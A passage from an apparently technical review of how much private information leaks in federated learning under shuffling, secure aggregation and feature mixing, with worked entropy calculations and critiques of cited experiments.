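
Wang and colleagues analyse an observer who sees all the clients' labels, with each client's k labels kept together but the clients in random order. They ignore the order of the labels within a client, so a label batch is described by how many samples fall in each class. The number of possible batches is

m = C(c + k − 1, k),

which counts the ways to choose k items from c kinds when repeats are allowed. With two classes and two samples, there are three batches: two dogs, two cats, or one of each. They are not equally likely. If dogs and cats are equally common, one of each has probability 1/2 and the other two have probability 1/4.

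Wang and colleagues define two kinds of label leakage about the target's batch B. The first is for an observer who initially assumes that all classes are equally common and then learns the true distribution:

H(B | uniform classes) − H(B | true classes).

In the clinic where 91% of patients share one diagnosis, this is 3.32 − 0.72 = 2.6 bits for a client with one label. This information is about the population, and the observer could also get it from published health statistics, whether or not the client took part. For a balanced dataset such as CIFAR-10, the value is zero.

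The second kind is for an observer who already knows the true distribution and then sees the shuffled list. Let C record how many clients sent each batch. The leakage is

H(B | true classes) − H(B | C).

To calculate the second term, suppose that three of eight clients sent two dogs. The observer can't tell which client sent which upload, so the probability that Ana sent two dogs is 3/8. Wang and colleagues use Bayes' rule to prove that this probability doesn't depend on how rare dogs are in the population. The class distribution cancels out because every way of matching the eight clients to the eight uploads is equally likely.

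The leakage provably tends to zero as the number of clients, n, grows. By the law of large numbers, the share of clients who sent each batch approaches that batch's true probability. An observer who sees a long enough shuffled list therefore learns almost nothing beyond what they already knew about the population.

For a particular list, this leakage can be negative. Suppose that 90% of people are healthy and 10% are ill, and that there are two clients with one label each. The observer starts with 0.47 bits of uncertainty about Ana's label. If the list contains one healthy person and one ill person, the uncertainty rises to 1 bit, so the leakage is −0.53 bits. But the average leakage over all possible lists is H(B) − H(B|C), the mutual information I(B;C), which cannot be negative. In this example it is 0.29 bits.

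### How fast the leakage falls

The law of large numbers does not say how many clients are enough. Su and colleagues derive a rate for uploads that take one of m values, when all clients draw their values independently from the same distribution. Let p be the probability of one value, X the number of clients who send it, and f(t) = t ln t. The average leakage in nats is exactly

Σ ( E[f(X/n)] − f(p) ),

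with the sum running over all m values. To approximate it:

1. The fraction X/n equals p on average, and its variance is p(1 − p)/n.
2. The function f curves upwards, with second derivative 1/p at p. Variation in X/n therefore raises the average of f by about half of 1/p times the variance, which is (1 − p)/(2n).
3. The m probabilities add up to 1, so the sum of (1 − p)/(2n) over all values is (m − 1)/(2n).

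The leakage is therefore about (m − 1)/(2n) nats, or 0.72(m − 1)/n bits. For n = 100 clients, each with one label from m = 10 classes, this is 0.065 bits. That is twice the bound for an observer who sees one record from the pool, so that bound does not apply to an observer who sees the whole list.

*Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) derives the same (m − 1)/(2n) for the average amount by which a sample's entropy falls below that of the population it came from. Like the leakage formula, this is only the first term of an expansion, and it is accurate only when there are many more samples than possible values. In *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026), correcting estimates of mutual information with a term of this type changed them by only 0.11 bits on average when samples were plentiful, but produced impossible values as low as −3.2 bits when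 samples were scarce.

Two other limits hold for any number of clients. Jiao, Venkat and colleagues (2014), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions*, give an upper bound on the shortfall in entropy, which is also an upper bound on the leakage:

I(B;C) ≤ log₂(1 + (m − 1)/n) bits.

The shuffled list contains only n uploads, so it leaves at most log₂ n bits of uncertainty about which one is Ana's. The leakage is therefore at least H(B) − log₂ n.

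### The same samples, divided among fewer clients

Suppose a dataset the size of the CIFAR-10 training set (50,000 samples in ten balanced classes) is divided equally among the clients. The leakage then depends heavily on how many samples each client holds.

| Samples per client, k | Clients, n | Possible batches, m | Entropy of a batch | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 10 | 3.32 bits | 0.0001 bits |
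| 2 | 25,000 | 55 | 5.74 bits | 0.002 bits |
| 4 | 12,500 | 715 | 9.29 bits | 0.04 bits |
| 8 | 6,250 | 24,310 | 13.86 bits | 1.7 bits |
| 16 | 3,125 | 2,042,975 | 18.96 bits | 7.4 bits |

With k = 4, there are about 17 clients for every possible batch. The approximate formula gives 714/25,000 = 0.029 nats, or 0.04 bits, which is less than 0.5% of the batch's entropy.

With k = 8, the division Wang and colleagues used to compare bandwidth, there are almost four times as many possible batches as clients. The approximate formula gives 2.8 bits, the upper bound is 2.3 bits, and the exact sum gives 1.7 bits.

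With k = 16, the approximate formula gives 472 bits, far more than the batch contains, so the lower bound is more useful. The list leaves at most log₂ 3125 = 11.6 bits of uncertainty about the batch, so at least 7.3 bits leak. The true value is barely higher because even the most likely batch has a probability of only about 1 in 30,600, and most clients send a unique batch.

Wang and colleagues plot the entropy of a batch before and after the observer sees the shuffled labels, keeping the total number of samples fixed. The two curves are nearly equal for small k and then separate quickly, as in the table. They conclude that label privacy "completely leaks" when k is above 16. The threshold is about right for a dataset of this size, but the leak is incomplete by their own measure. At k = 16, the observer still has 11.6 of the original 19 bits of uncertainty. At k = 100, with 500 clients, about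 9 of 32 bits remain.

But an observer can see the contents of every batch, so the remaining uncertainty is almost entirely about which batch is Ana's, and a little information about her can remove most of it. If the observer learns that seven of her sixteen pictures show ships, only a handful of the 3,125 batches are likely to match, and each of those shows all of its owner's labels.

Recruiting more clients can make up for larger batches, but the number needed grows quickly. The upper bound guarantees leakage of at most 0.1 bits with about 10,000 clients for k = 4, 340,000 for k = 8 and 28 million for k = 16.

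It would be easier to break up the batches by having every client send its samples through the shuffler separately. In the one-upload protocol, the server trains on individual samples and does not need to know which ones came from the same client. The server would then learn from the labels only how many samples the whole group had in each class. For k = 16, the leakage about all of Ana's labels together would fall from 7.4 bits to about (c − 1)/(2n) nats, or 0.002 bits. This works only if nothing else in the uploads shows which samples came from the same client.

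### Clients who differ from the crowd

These results assume that every client's labels come from the same distribution. Suppose instead that Ana's label follows a distribution P and everyone else's follows Q, and that the observer knows both. Su and colleagues show that an upload z is then Ana's with probability proportional to P(z)/Q(z).

For example, suppose each client has one label from ten classes. The other clients' labels are spread evenly across the classes, but Ana's is "ship" with probability one half, and the other nine classes are equally likely. The ratio P/Q is 5 for "ship" and 0.56 for any other label, so each ship in the list is nine times as likely to be Ana's as each upload with a different label. Among 1,000 clients there are about 100 ships, and each has about a 0.5% chance of being hers.

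As n grows, the information about which upload is hers approaches the Kullback-Leibler divergence of P from Q, which measures how different the two distributions are:

Σ P(z) log₂ [P(z)/Q(z)].

In this example, the observer gains 0.74 bits about which upload is Ana's. Adding clients does not reduce this gain, but it does make her upload harder to find. Picking out one upload among 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so an observer who has gained 0.74 is about as uncertain as if Ana were hidden among 600 identical clients. With a million clients, the equivalent number is 600,000.

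The information about the label itself still vanishes. If pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of class i under P and Q, it is approximately

(1/2n) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/qᵢ nats,

which comes to 5.2/n bits here, or 0.005 bits with 1,000 clients. The observer already knew that Ana's label was probably a ship, and a list with plenty of every label says almost nothing more about hers.

The observer's chance of identifying the right upload follows a similar pattern. In *Bayesian Advantage of Re-Identification Attack in the Shuffle Model*, Su, Cheng and Wang (2025) prove that this chance is exactly 1/n when P and Q are the same. When they differ, and the other clients can send everything Ana can, the chance is at most M/n, where M is the largest value of P/Q. In the example, the best possible guess is right at most five times as often as a random one.

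Larger batches make an unusual client much easier to find, because the divergence is multiplied by the batch size k if the labels in a batch are independent. The divergence is 2.9 bits for k = 4 and 11.8 bits for k = 16, which is slightly more than the 11.6 bits needed to pick out one upload among 3,125. The formula for large n no longer applies at k = 16, but the observer could often identify Ana's batch and read all her labels.

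Leakage about the label also doesn't approach zero as more clients join if Ana might send something that nobody else can. Suppose she has a 1% chance of having a disease that no other client could have. Su and colleagues' formula then gives a leakage of at least 0.08 bits, however many clients take part. This leakage is small on average, but if she does have the disease, the list reveals it with certainty.

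Su and colleagues prove that, for large n, the crowd that best hides the value of Ana's label has qᵢ proportional to √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)), rather than equal to her own distribution pᵢ. In the example, about 20% of the other clients' labels would be ships, and the leakage would be 3.3/n nats, compared with 3.6/n for the evenly spread crowd and 4.5/n for a crowd with exactly Ana's distribution. A crowd like Ana has too few of her less likely labels, so each one that appears is more informative. However, any difference between Ana and the crowd makes it easier to find her upload. The result is relevant to systems that hide a user's real password among decoys, where designers usually try to make the decoys resemble real passwords.

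### Mixed crowds

In practice, the other clients also differ from one another. Su and colleagues handle this by counting only the probability that those clients have in common. Suppose half of the others are healthy with probability 0.3 and ill with probability 0.7, and the rest are healthy or ill with probability 0.5 each. Every client is then healthy with probability at least 0.3 and ill with probability at least 0.5, so they treat each one as sending "healthy" with probability 0.3, "ill" with probability 0.5, and a blank with the remaining 0.2.

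The blanks in the simplified list don't help hide a client's data. Anyone who knows the clients' distributions could fill them in to produce a realistic list, so by the data processing inequality, the real list leaks no more than the simplified one. If Ana is healthy with probability 0.4, her leakage is at most about 0.92/n bits for n clients, or 0.0009 bits for 1,000.

A client who is certain to be healthy would reduce the common probability of "ill" to zero and ruin the bound. Leaving such a client out of the calculation is better, though it makes n slightly smaller. This doesn't always work, for example when half of the clients hold only animal pictures and the other half only vehicle pictures. The two halves have no labels in common, so the bound is useless for a client who might hold either kind. The shuffled list would still hide that client's label well, because it contains plenty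 of both. Su and colleagues leave open whether another method could analyse such cases directly.

The bound also requires the clients' data to be independent. If everyone in Ana's household reports the same infection, the shuffled labels are all identical and reveal hers as clearly as a list with names would.

### Features attached to the labels

The calculations for label batches treat the labels as the whole upload. In the one-upload protocol, 4096 features accompany each label, and shuffling does much less to hide them. An observer who sees the shuffled list lacks only the knowledge of which upload came from whom, and for Ana's upload that amounts to at most log₂ n bits. So, for any kind of upload,

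shuffled leakage ≥ named leakage − log₂ n.

Shuffling can therefore remove at most 13.6 bits with 12,500 clients, and 20 bits with a million. This is enough to hide a few labels but makes little difference to a picture whose features leak thousands of bits. Wang and colleagues think shuffling is unlikely to cancel feature leakage. They find the entropy of features too hard to analyse, and use differential privacy for features instead.

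Detailed features also put the labels at risk. If the features show which hospital's scanner took an image, the server knows which hospital sent the upload and can read the diagnosis sent with it.

Experiments suggest that matching shuffled model updates to clients is a practical threat. Athanasiou, Jung and Palamidessi (2024) point out in *Protection against Source Inference Attacks in Federated Learning using Unary Encoding* that an observer with some statistics about the clients' data may be able to do this. Their experiments on several models and datasets in a later paper, *Protection against Source Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (2026), confirm that standard shuffling does not stop an observer from working out which client holds a given record.

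*IntraShuffler* (Riya, Kotevska and Sun, 2026) tested an attack on updates to which clients had already added noise. In each of 50 rounds, 20 of the 200 clients took part. The server knew how much noise each update contained, because it gave cleaner updates more weight. It used one trained network to remove some of the noise and another to infer broad facts about the client's data, such as whether a household used electricity mainly by day or by night. These inferences were 78% accurate without a shuffler and 69% accurate with one. For the clients who added the least noise, accuracy fell from 81% to 72%.

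The conditions favoured the attacker, since each update was shuffled with only 19 others and had a visible noise level. The accuracies also measure how well the server could infer the type of household, which reveals less than identifying the household that sent the update. But they show that an update can keep most of its revealing structure after the sender's identity is removed.

Riya and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 33% by shuffling each parameter separately within groups of clients, so that no complete update reached the server. The server could still train because it needed only the sum of the updates. Feature uploads cannot be broken up this way because the server's layers need all of a sample's features together.

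### Who runs the shuffler

The shuffler can link each upload to the client that sent it, at least when the upload arrives. If it passes these links to the server, the leakage in the example with k = 4 rises from 0.04 bits to the full 9.29 bits. Riya and colleagues note that clients are then protected only by any noise they added themselves. Athanasiou and colleagues argue that trusting a shuffler is still a smaller assumption than trusting the server. Shuffling is simple and can be divided among several parties or done in trusted hardware.

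Clients who collude with the server do not help hide the other clients' uploads, so n should count only the clients whose uploads the observer does not already know. If only 500 of the 12,500 clients in the example were honest, the upper bound on the leakage would rise from 0.08 bits to 1.3 bits.

### Adding noise before shuffling

Shuffling alone does not help Ana against an observer who already knows everyone else's data, and her upload leaks its full entropy for any n. Clients can protect themselves against this observer by randomising their uploads before sending them to the shuffler.

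Su and colleagues prove that if each client's randomisation satisfies local differential privacy with parameter ε (and δ = 0), then

I(X₁; Z | X₂, …, Xₙ) ≤ (e^ε − 1)/(2n) nats, to first order.

Here X₁ is Ana's data and Z is the shuffled list. The observer knows the other clients' data but cannot predict exactly what they sent, so their noise now hides Ana. The proof again uses only what the clients have in common, which is that local differential privacy gives every possible upload some minimum probability whatever a client's data are. The observer cannot remove this shared randomness, so it hides Ana's upload among the others.

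In the earlier example of clients who send their true bit with probability 3/4, e^ε is 3 and a named upload leaks 0.19 bits. When 1,000 clients' uploads are shuffled, the bound limits the leakage about each client's bit to 0.0014 bits, even for an observer who knows the other 999 true bits. The actual leakage to that observer is about 0.00024 bits, about a sixth of the bound.

The shuffled uploads leak at most 2ε nats of information about which one is Ana's, or 3.2 bits in this example, and this limit does not fall as clients join. But the chance of picking out her upload does fall, since Su and colleagues prove in their work on re-identification that it is at most e^ε/n, or 3/n here.

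The bound on the leakage about Ana's data holds whether or not clients' data are independent, but it covers only what her upload reveals to an observer who already knows everyone else's data. If all 1,000 clients have the same bit, an observer who knows none of the bits can recover it from the majority of the noisy uploads. The bound still holds, because an observer who knew the other 999 bits would already know hers.

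For larger uploads, useful protection requires a lot of noise. Suppose that 12,500 clients hold four labels each, and that each client sends its true label batch with probability 1/2 and otherwise sends one of the other 714 possible batches at random. Then e^ε is 714, and the bound on leakage is about 0.04 bits. This is almost the same as the leakage without noise, but the bound also holds against an observer who knows everyone else's labels. However, about half of the label batches that the server receives are false.

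## What happens to leakage when many clients' uploads are added together?

Adding uploads together hides what each one contains as well as who sent it, whereas shuffling hides only the sender. The total of Ana, Ben and Cem's numbers still reveals something about Ana's number, and in simple cases we can calculate exactly how much.

### What a sum reveals about one upload

Let X₁ be Ana's upload and Sₙ the sum of all n uploads, which are independent and have the same distribution.

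1. The leakage is the fall in uncertainty about the sum when somebody learns Ana's upload: I(X₁;Sₙ) = H(Sₙ) − H(Sₙ|X₁).
2. Anyone who knows Ana's upload can subtract it, so the remaining uncertainty is about the sum of the other n − 1 uploads.
3. The leakage is therefore H(Sₙ) − H(Sₙ₋₁).

The amount of information the sum leaks about Ana equals the entropy her upload adds to the sum. Adding one upload considerably changes the spread of a sum of two uploads but barely changes the spread of a sum of a thousand.

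Suppose Ana and Ben each flip a fair coin and upload 0 or 1. The sum is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. Ben's coin alone has an entropy of 1 bit, so the sum leaks 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 bits about Ana's. Half the time the sum is 0 or 2, which reveals her coin, and otherwise it is 1, which reveals nothing about it.

If the uploads are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the sum has variance nσ² and entropy ½ log₂(2πe nσ²). Subtracting the same expression for n − 1 uploads leaves

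I(X₁;Sₙ) = ½ log₂(n/(n − 1)).

| Clients | Leakage per number uploaded |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 bits |
| 10 | 0.076 bits |
| 100 | 0.0072 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.00072 bits |

For large n this is about 0.72/n bits. The standard deviation cancels out, so clients can't reduce the leakage by scaling their uploads down. The shuffling formula also gives 0.72/n bits when each client sends a single bit, because the sum and the shuffled list then both show only how many clients sent a 1.

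In *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output*, Baccarini, Blanton and Zou (2022) derived the same formula for Boston pay surveys, where employees' salaries enter an encrypted calculation that outputs only the average. They also proved that the number an attacker enters doesn't affect how much they learn, since the attacker can subtract it. If the attacker targets t people at once and q others take part, the leakage about the group is ½ log₂((t + q)/q).

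The designers of the Boston survey recommended at least five contributors. With four people besides Ana, the formula gives 0.16 bits. Baccarini and colleagues found that normal, uniform, Poisson and log-normal inputs (log-normal is a common model of salaries) all leak nearly the same amount once at least four others take part. They also found that the leakage was below 5% of the input's entropy with five others and below 1% with 24. For continuous inputs such as salaries, that percentage depends on the unit of measurement, so the number of bits is a better guide.

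### Uploads that are not normally distributed

The central limit theorem extends the result to other distributions. Divide the sum by √n to keep its variance constant, and call the result Fₙ. The leakage becomes

[H(Fₙ) − H(Fₙ₋₁)] + ½ log₂(n/(n − 1)).

The second term is the leakage for normal uploads. The bracket measures how much closer to a normal distribution the sum gets when Ana joins. A version of the central limit theorem for entropy shows that, for uploads with a smooth density and no extreme tails, the entropy of Fₙ is below that of a normal distribution with the same variance by at most a constant divided by n. The normal distribution has the highest entropy for its variance, so the bracket is at most the shortfall at n − 1. Both terms therefore shrink at least as fast as a constant divided by n.

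Another theorem states that the entropy of Fₙ never falls as more uploads are added, so the bracket is never negative. For continuous uploads, a sum therefore leaks at least as much as the normal formula gives.

The smooth density is an important condition. Suppose each client encodes one of three answers as 1, 100 or 10,000. If ten clients' uploads sum to 30,502, three clients must have sent 10,000, five sent 100 and two sent 1. The server can therefore recover the complete shuffled list, and the leakage is about 1.44/n bits, twice the normal value. With more possible answers and more digits, the gap can be much larger. If the uploads are detailed enough, a sum may leak just as much as the shuffled list.

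### A bound for federated learning

Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, applied this reasoning to gradients. In each round, every client computes the average gradient over a batch of b samples, and the server sees only the sum across clients. They proved that the sum leaks at most

(r/2) ln(n/(n − 1)) + C r/((n − 1) b) nats

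about one client's gradient. Here r is the number of effective dimensions, meaning the number of independent directions in which a client's gradient varies, and C depends on how far the gradient of a single sample is from normal.

The theorem requires all clients' samples to be independent draws from one distribution. It also assumes that a linear transformation can turn the gradient into r fully independent components. Normally distributed gradients meet this condition. Another version of the theorem doesn't require independent components, but it does require a density with a single peak and rapidly falling tails.

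Elkordy and colleagues defend the assumption of independent components by citing models of gradient noise that work well for image classifiers. They acknowledge that those models require a smooth loss function, which rules out networks with ReLU or max-pooling layers. Some of the networks in their experiments use ReLU, so the theorem does not strictly cover them.

Leakage grows in proportion to r, the number of effective dimensions, which may be far smaller than the number of parameters. Zhang, Psounis and Avestimehr (2024), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition*, note that when a network has more parameters than training samples, its gradients cannot vary in every direction, and that they tend to settle into a small subspace during training. A network with ten times as many parameters therefore does not necessarily leak ten times as much.

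Increasing the batch size b shrinks the second term of the bound, because an average over many samples is already close to normally distributed, but the first term doesn't depend on b. Larger batches therefore cannot push the bound for the whole batch below the first term. They do protect individual samples, since the same number of bits is spread over more of them.

Dropout and collusion increase leakage because, as with shuffling, n counts only the honest clients whose uploads reach the server. If 1,000 clients start a round but only 100 of them are honest and stay connected, the leakage per dimension is 0.0072 bits instead of 0.00072.

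The bound limits average leakage, but Zhang and colleagues show that it does not limit leakage in the worst case. They also show that the conditions under which summing uploads alone provides differential privacy rarely hold in practice.

### How the leakage adds up

A leak of 0.00072 bits per dimension adds up because gradients have many dimensions. With r = 10,000 and n = 1,000, the first term of the bound is 7.2 bits per round, about as much information as the labels of two samples in a ten-class problem. After T = 1,000 rounds, it reaches about 7,200 bits. The labels of eight samples contain only 26.6 bits, so a leak of this size could in principle reveal all of them and a good deal about the pictures. Keeping the total below 1 bit would require more than 7 million clients.

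Elkordy and colleagues bound the total leakage by adding up the bounds for each round. Their proof assumes that the clients' uploads in a round are independent of one another, given all the earlier sums. This holds if clients use fresh samples every round, but generally not if they keep training on the same data, because conditioning on the earlier sums then makes the clients' data statistically dependent.

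Suppose Ana always uses the number 4 and Ben the number 7. In the first round they upload their numbers, and the server receives only the sum, 11. In the second round they upload the squares, and the server receives 16 + 49 = 65. Only 4 and 7 have that sum and that sum of squares, so the server can recover both numbers, but not who holds which. For continuous numbers, the two sums together leak an infinite amount of information, though each alone leaks a modest amount. In the same way, if n clients each hold one number and upload its successive powers, the server can recover all n numbers after n rounds.

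Each round of training similarly adds up a new function of the same data. Separating the sums from a real network would be much harder, but mutual information doesn't depend on how hard that is. The 7,200 bits are therefore an extrapolation for clients who reuse their data, as most do. The true leakage could be higher, and its only certain upper limit is the entropy of the client's dataset.

**Sampling clients.** In practice, the server often picks only s of the n clients for each round. This means that fewer uploads hide Ana's in any round she joins, but she joins fewer rounds. The leading term is r/(2s) nats per round, and she takes part in Ts/n rounds on average, so the total is

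(Ts/n) · r/(2s) = Tr/(2n) nats.

The number of clients per round has cancelled out. Here are the totals for n = 1,000, r = 10,000 and T = 1,000, using the exact normal formula:

| Clients per round | Leakage per round | Rounds per client | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.2 bits | 1,000 | 7,217 bits |
| 100 | 72.5 bits | 100 | 7,250 bits |
| 10 | 760 bits | 10 | 7,600 bits |
| 2 | 5,000 bits | 2 | 10,000 bits |

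Group size noticeably affects total leakage only when groups are very small. To lower the total, the designer has to recruit more clients overall or train for fewer rounds. These totals are averages across clients, and a client that the server picks more often leaks more.

Changing the group can also expose someone whose upload stays the same. If Ana is the only person to leave a salary survey before its organisers repeat it, the difference between the two totals is her salary. If nobody leaves or joins, the second total is the same as the first. Baccarini and colleagues recommend replacing half the participants. With normally distributed salaries, the second survey then increases the leakage by about a third, and the formula gives the same increase whether Ana took part in both surveys or only one.

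### Experiments with 2 to 50 clients

Elkordy and colleagues also tried to measure the leakage. They divided MNIST and CIFAR-10 at random into 50 equal parts, so each client had 1,200 MNIST pictures or 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, and ran training with 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 clients. The models ranged from linear classifiers to a convolutional network with 82,554 parameters. They compared three training algorithms. In FedSGD, each client uploads one gradient from a batch of 32 pictures. In federated averaging, each client trains on all its pictures before uploading. FedProx is federated averaging with a penalty that keeps each client's model close to the shared one.

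They estimated the mutual information between one client's update and the sum using MINE, which trains a network to tell matched pairs from mismatched ones. They reported it as a percentage of the entropy of the pictures used. They also estimated that entropy with MINE, at 567 bits for an MNIST picture and 1,403 bits for a CIFAR-10 picture. The table converts their results for more than 20 clients back into bits.

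| Algorithm | Data | Reported leakage per round | In bits | In pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedSGD | MNIST | below 2% of a batch | below 363 | 0.6 |
| FedSGD | CIFAR-10 | below 5% of a batch | below 2,245 | 1.6 |
| Federated averaging | MNIST | below 0.1% of a client's data | below 680 | 1.2 |
| Federated averaging | CIFAR-10 | below 0.1% of a client's data | below 1,403 | 1.0 |
| FedProx | MNIST | below 0.12% of a client's data | below 816 | 1.4 |
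| FedProx | CIFAR-10 | below 0.12% of a client's data | below 1,684 | 1.2 |

The percentages make the leakage look smaller than it is. Five per cent of the information in a batch of 32 CIFAR-10 pictures is 2,245 bits, which is more than one whole picture contains by the same estimate. Federated averaging seems to leak a far smaller share than FedSGD mainly because the share is measured against a client's whole dataset instead of one batch. Elkordy and colleagues note that the amount leaked is similar.

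The results for batch size have the same problem. With FedSGD on CIFAR-10 and more than 20 clients, the reported leakage fell from about 12% with batches of 16 to less than 1% with batches of 256. Across the whole batch, that is about 2,700 bits for batches of 16 and up to 3,600 bits for batches of 256, so the total may not have fallen. This fits the theory that larger batches mostly spread the leakage over more pictures.

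Leakage rose with the number of passes clients made over their data before uploading, but less than proportionally. It fell as more clients joined, including in two cases the theorem does not cover: when clients held different mixes of classes, and on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters divided by writer.

In tests with linear models, total leakage grew in proportion to the number of rounds. FedSGD leaked less per round than federated averaging but learned more slowly. By 85% accuracy on MNIST, FedSGD had leaked about 750 bits per client, compared with about 390 for federated averaging.

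### Can these estimates be trusted?

The reported numbers of bits cannot be right, at least for FedSGD. Within a given round, all of MINE's samples came from the same model and the same set of pictures for each client. The paper describes only the client's choice of pictures for its batch as varying. There are about 2¹¹⁵ ways to choose 16 pictures out of 1,000, so a client's upload had at most 115 bits of entropy, and the sum could not reveal more than that. The reported 12% corresponds to about 2,700 bits. On MNIST the limit is 119 bits, and the reported 4% corresponds to 363 bits.

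The excess probably arises because MINE's scoring network can memorise which updates and sums belong together when the number of samples is limited. The entropies of 567 and 1,403 bits are also doubtful, since they are far above McAllester and Stratos's limit on what a guaranteed lower bound can certify from datasets of this size.

Besides having such large errors, the estimator may not show the right trend. In a further test with a linear model and very little added noise, the reported leakage fell from 0.234% with two clients to 0.046% with 1,000, a factor of five, while the normal formula predicts a factor of about 700. The added noise may account for part of the difference. Some other results are hard to reconcile with each other. With federated averaging and batches of 32, leakage was below 0.1% for more than 20 clients, but a separate test with 20 clients gave 0.8% for batches of 16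 and 0.3% for batches of 256.

Elkordy and colleagues also tested leakage without MINE, using a reconstruction attack. They ran Deep Leakage from Gradients, which searches for images whose gradient matches the observed one, on the summed gradients of a single-layer network trained on MNIST. The reconstructions became steadily worse as more clients joined. This supports the claim that adding uploads together hides individual clients, but the test covered only one attack, on a small network in the first round of training.

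### What secure aggregation guarantees

All these calculations assume that the server sees the sum and nothing else, which is what secure aggregation is meant to ensure. Zhu, Wan and Caire (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning*, state the guarantee in terms of mutual information:

I(all uploads; everything the server and colluders see | the sum, the colluders' uploads) = 0.

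So the server and its colluders learn nothing beyond what they can work out from the sum and their own uploads, even if they also see masked uploads that arrive too late to be included in the sum. The guarantee doesn't limit what they can learn from the sum itself, so the entropy calculation is also needed.

The protocol has three stages: clients exchange random keys, then upload their masked gradients, and finally send the server just enough information to remove the combined mask from the sum. Clients may drop out during either of the last two stages, with a different dropout limit for each.

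If up to *a* of the *n* clients may collude with the server, at least *a* + 1 clients must respond when the server removes the mask. Otherwise, the colluders could remove masks by themselves. At most *n* − *a* − 1 clients can therefore drop out at this stage, or 699 if there are 1,000 clients and 300 possible colluders. *Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation With Heterogeneous Client Quantization* (2026) gives the same condition for a protocol in which clients round their updates to different levels of precision.

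The upload stage tolerates more dropouts, and the protocol of Zhu and colleagues still works if only one client uploads. The sum is then that client's gradient, so the client has no protection, even though the guarantee that the server learns nothing beyond the sum still holds. A client is also unprotected if all the others collude. A system therefore needs its own minimum number of honest uploads, which the leakage formula can help to set.

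This form of security, which holds against unlimited computing power, also requires a lot of communication. Each client sends every other client key material as long as a whole gradient. With 1,000 clients and the network of 82,554 parameters, this is about 2.6 gigabits per client for each sum, if each parameter takes 32 bits. Zhu and colleagues prove that no protocol of this kind can reduce the total by more than half. Removing the mask takes much less communication, but they show that this stage is necessary even if no client drops out. Practical systems avoid most of the communication by expanding short shared keys into long masks, so their security depends on the attacker having limited computing power.

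### Adding or mixing features

Adding clients' uploads together could protect features far better than shuffling them does. Suppose each client has 4096 independent, normally distributed features. Shuffling ten clients' uploads reduces the leakage, which may be infinite, by at most 3.3 bits. Adding them reduces the leakage about each client to 311 bits, and with 100 clients it would be 30 bits. However, the server usually needs each sample's features separately, which makes adding them difficult to use.

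Vertical federated learning is an exception if the label holder just adds the clients' outputs for each person. A bank, a retailer and a hospital could then use secure aggregation to show the label holder only the total. If their outputs were independent and normally distributed, the total would leak 0.29 bits about each number the bank sends.

However, the outputs describe the same person and may be correlated. If every pair of outputs has correlation ρ, the leakage per number is

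½ log₂(n/(n − 1)) + ½ log₂(1/(1 − ρ)).

Adding clients reduces only the first term. With ρ = 0.5, the second term is 0.5 bits, so even a thousand clients would leak more than two clients with independent outputs. Summing also cannot hide the label, however many clients contribute, because the total has to predict it.

When clients hold data about different people, the server can train on artificial samples that combine several clients' features. Oh, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning with Vision Transformers using Patch-Wise Random and Noisy CutMix*, propose a method for vision transformers, which keep separate features for each patch of a picture:

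1. A trusted intermediary, called the mixer, forms a group of g clients and randomly assigns each patch position to one of them.
2. Each client adds noise to its features and sends only the patches it was assigned, along with its label scaled by its share of the patches.
3. The mixer assembles the patches into one complete set of features, adds up the scaled labels, and sends both to the server.
4. The server trains on the result, and the mixer returns to each client the part of the gradient that belongs to its patches.

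With two clients, the server might receive a set of features that is 60% dog and 40% cat, and a label with the same proportions. If the noise is small, the server can read both clients' labels from those proportions. The patches also remain readable, so the method works more like shuffling within a small group and withholding most of each picture. A related method, Mixup, takes a weighted average of the clients' complete features, which is closer to a true sum.

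Oh and colleagues use a variant of differential privacy to calculate guarantees for mixing patches and for averaging. If the clients have equal shares, mixing patches divides the privacy parameter for the features by the group size, g, and averaging divides it by g². Both methods divide the parameter for the labels by g². Recruiting more clients therefore doesn't improve these factors unless the groups also grow. Larger groups generally reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10, with the sharpest fall between two and three clients. With the group size fixed, adding clients improved accuracy, at least up to ten, the most they tested.

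The evidence from reconstruction attacks is less clear. The table gives the squared error of an inverse network trained on the full CIFAR-10 set, with no added noise and one setting for how evenly clients share the patches.

| Method | Groups of 2 | Groups of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 0.116 | 0.308 |
| Mixup | 0.172 | 0.396 |
| Random patches | 0.187 | 0.312 |

Larger groups appear to make reconstruction much harder, but the error also rises from 0.116 to 0.308 without mixing, where group size should make no difference. Either something other than mixing changed between the tests, or the results vary a lot from run to run. In groups of four, random patches gave almost the same error as no mixing.

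Much of the protection seems to come from withholding patches. In a separate test, the reconstruction error was 0.006 without any defence, 0.043 when the mixer filled the gaps with other clients' patches, and 0.083 when the gaps stayed empty. Filling the gaps did more for accuracy than for protection, with accuracy at 76% when they were filled and 65% when they were empty.

Repeated training may weaken even this protection. The mixer assigns new patches in every pass through the data, and Oh and colleagues trained for 600 passes. In groups of four with equal shares, a client reveals a quarter of a picture's patches in each pass, but after ten passes it has sent about 94% of them at least once. A server that could recognise patches from the same picture could piece most of it together. The parameter in their privacy guarantee reflects this risk by growing in proportion to the number of passes.

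## When does adding clients fail to protect a client?

Other clients hide Ana's data only if the server receives her upload already combined with theirs. Even then, the protection may fail for her even if it works for the average client.

### Uploads that are never mixed

In plain, U-shaped and split federated learning, the server reads each client's features separately. Let X₁ be Ana's data and Z₁, …, Zₙ the uploads of all n clients. The total leakage about Ana splits into two parts:

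I(X₁; Z₁, …, Zₙ) = I(X₁; Z₁) + I(X₁; Z₂, …, Zₙ | Z₁).

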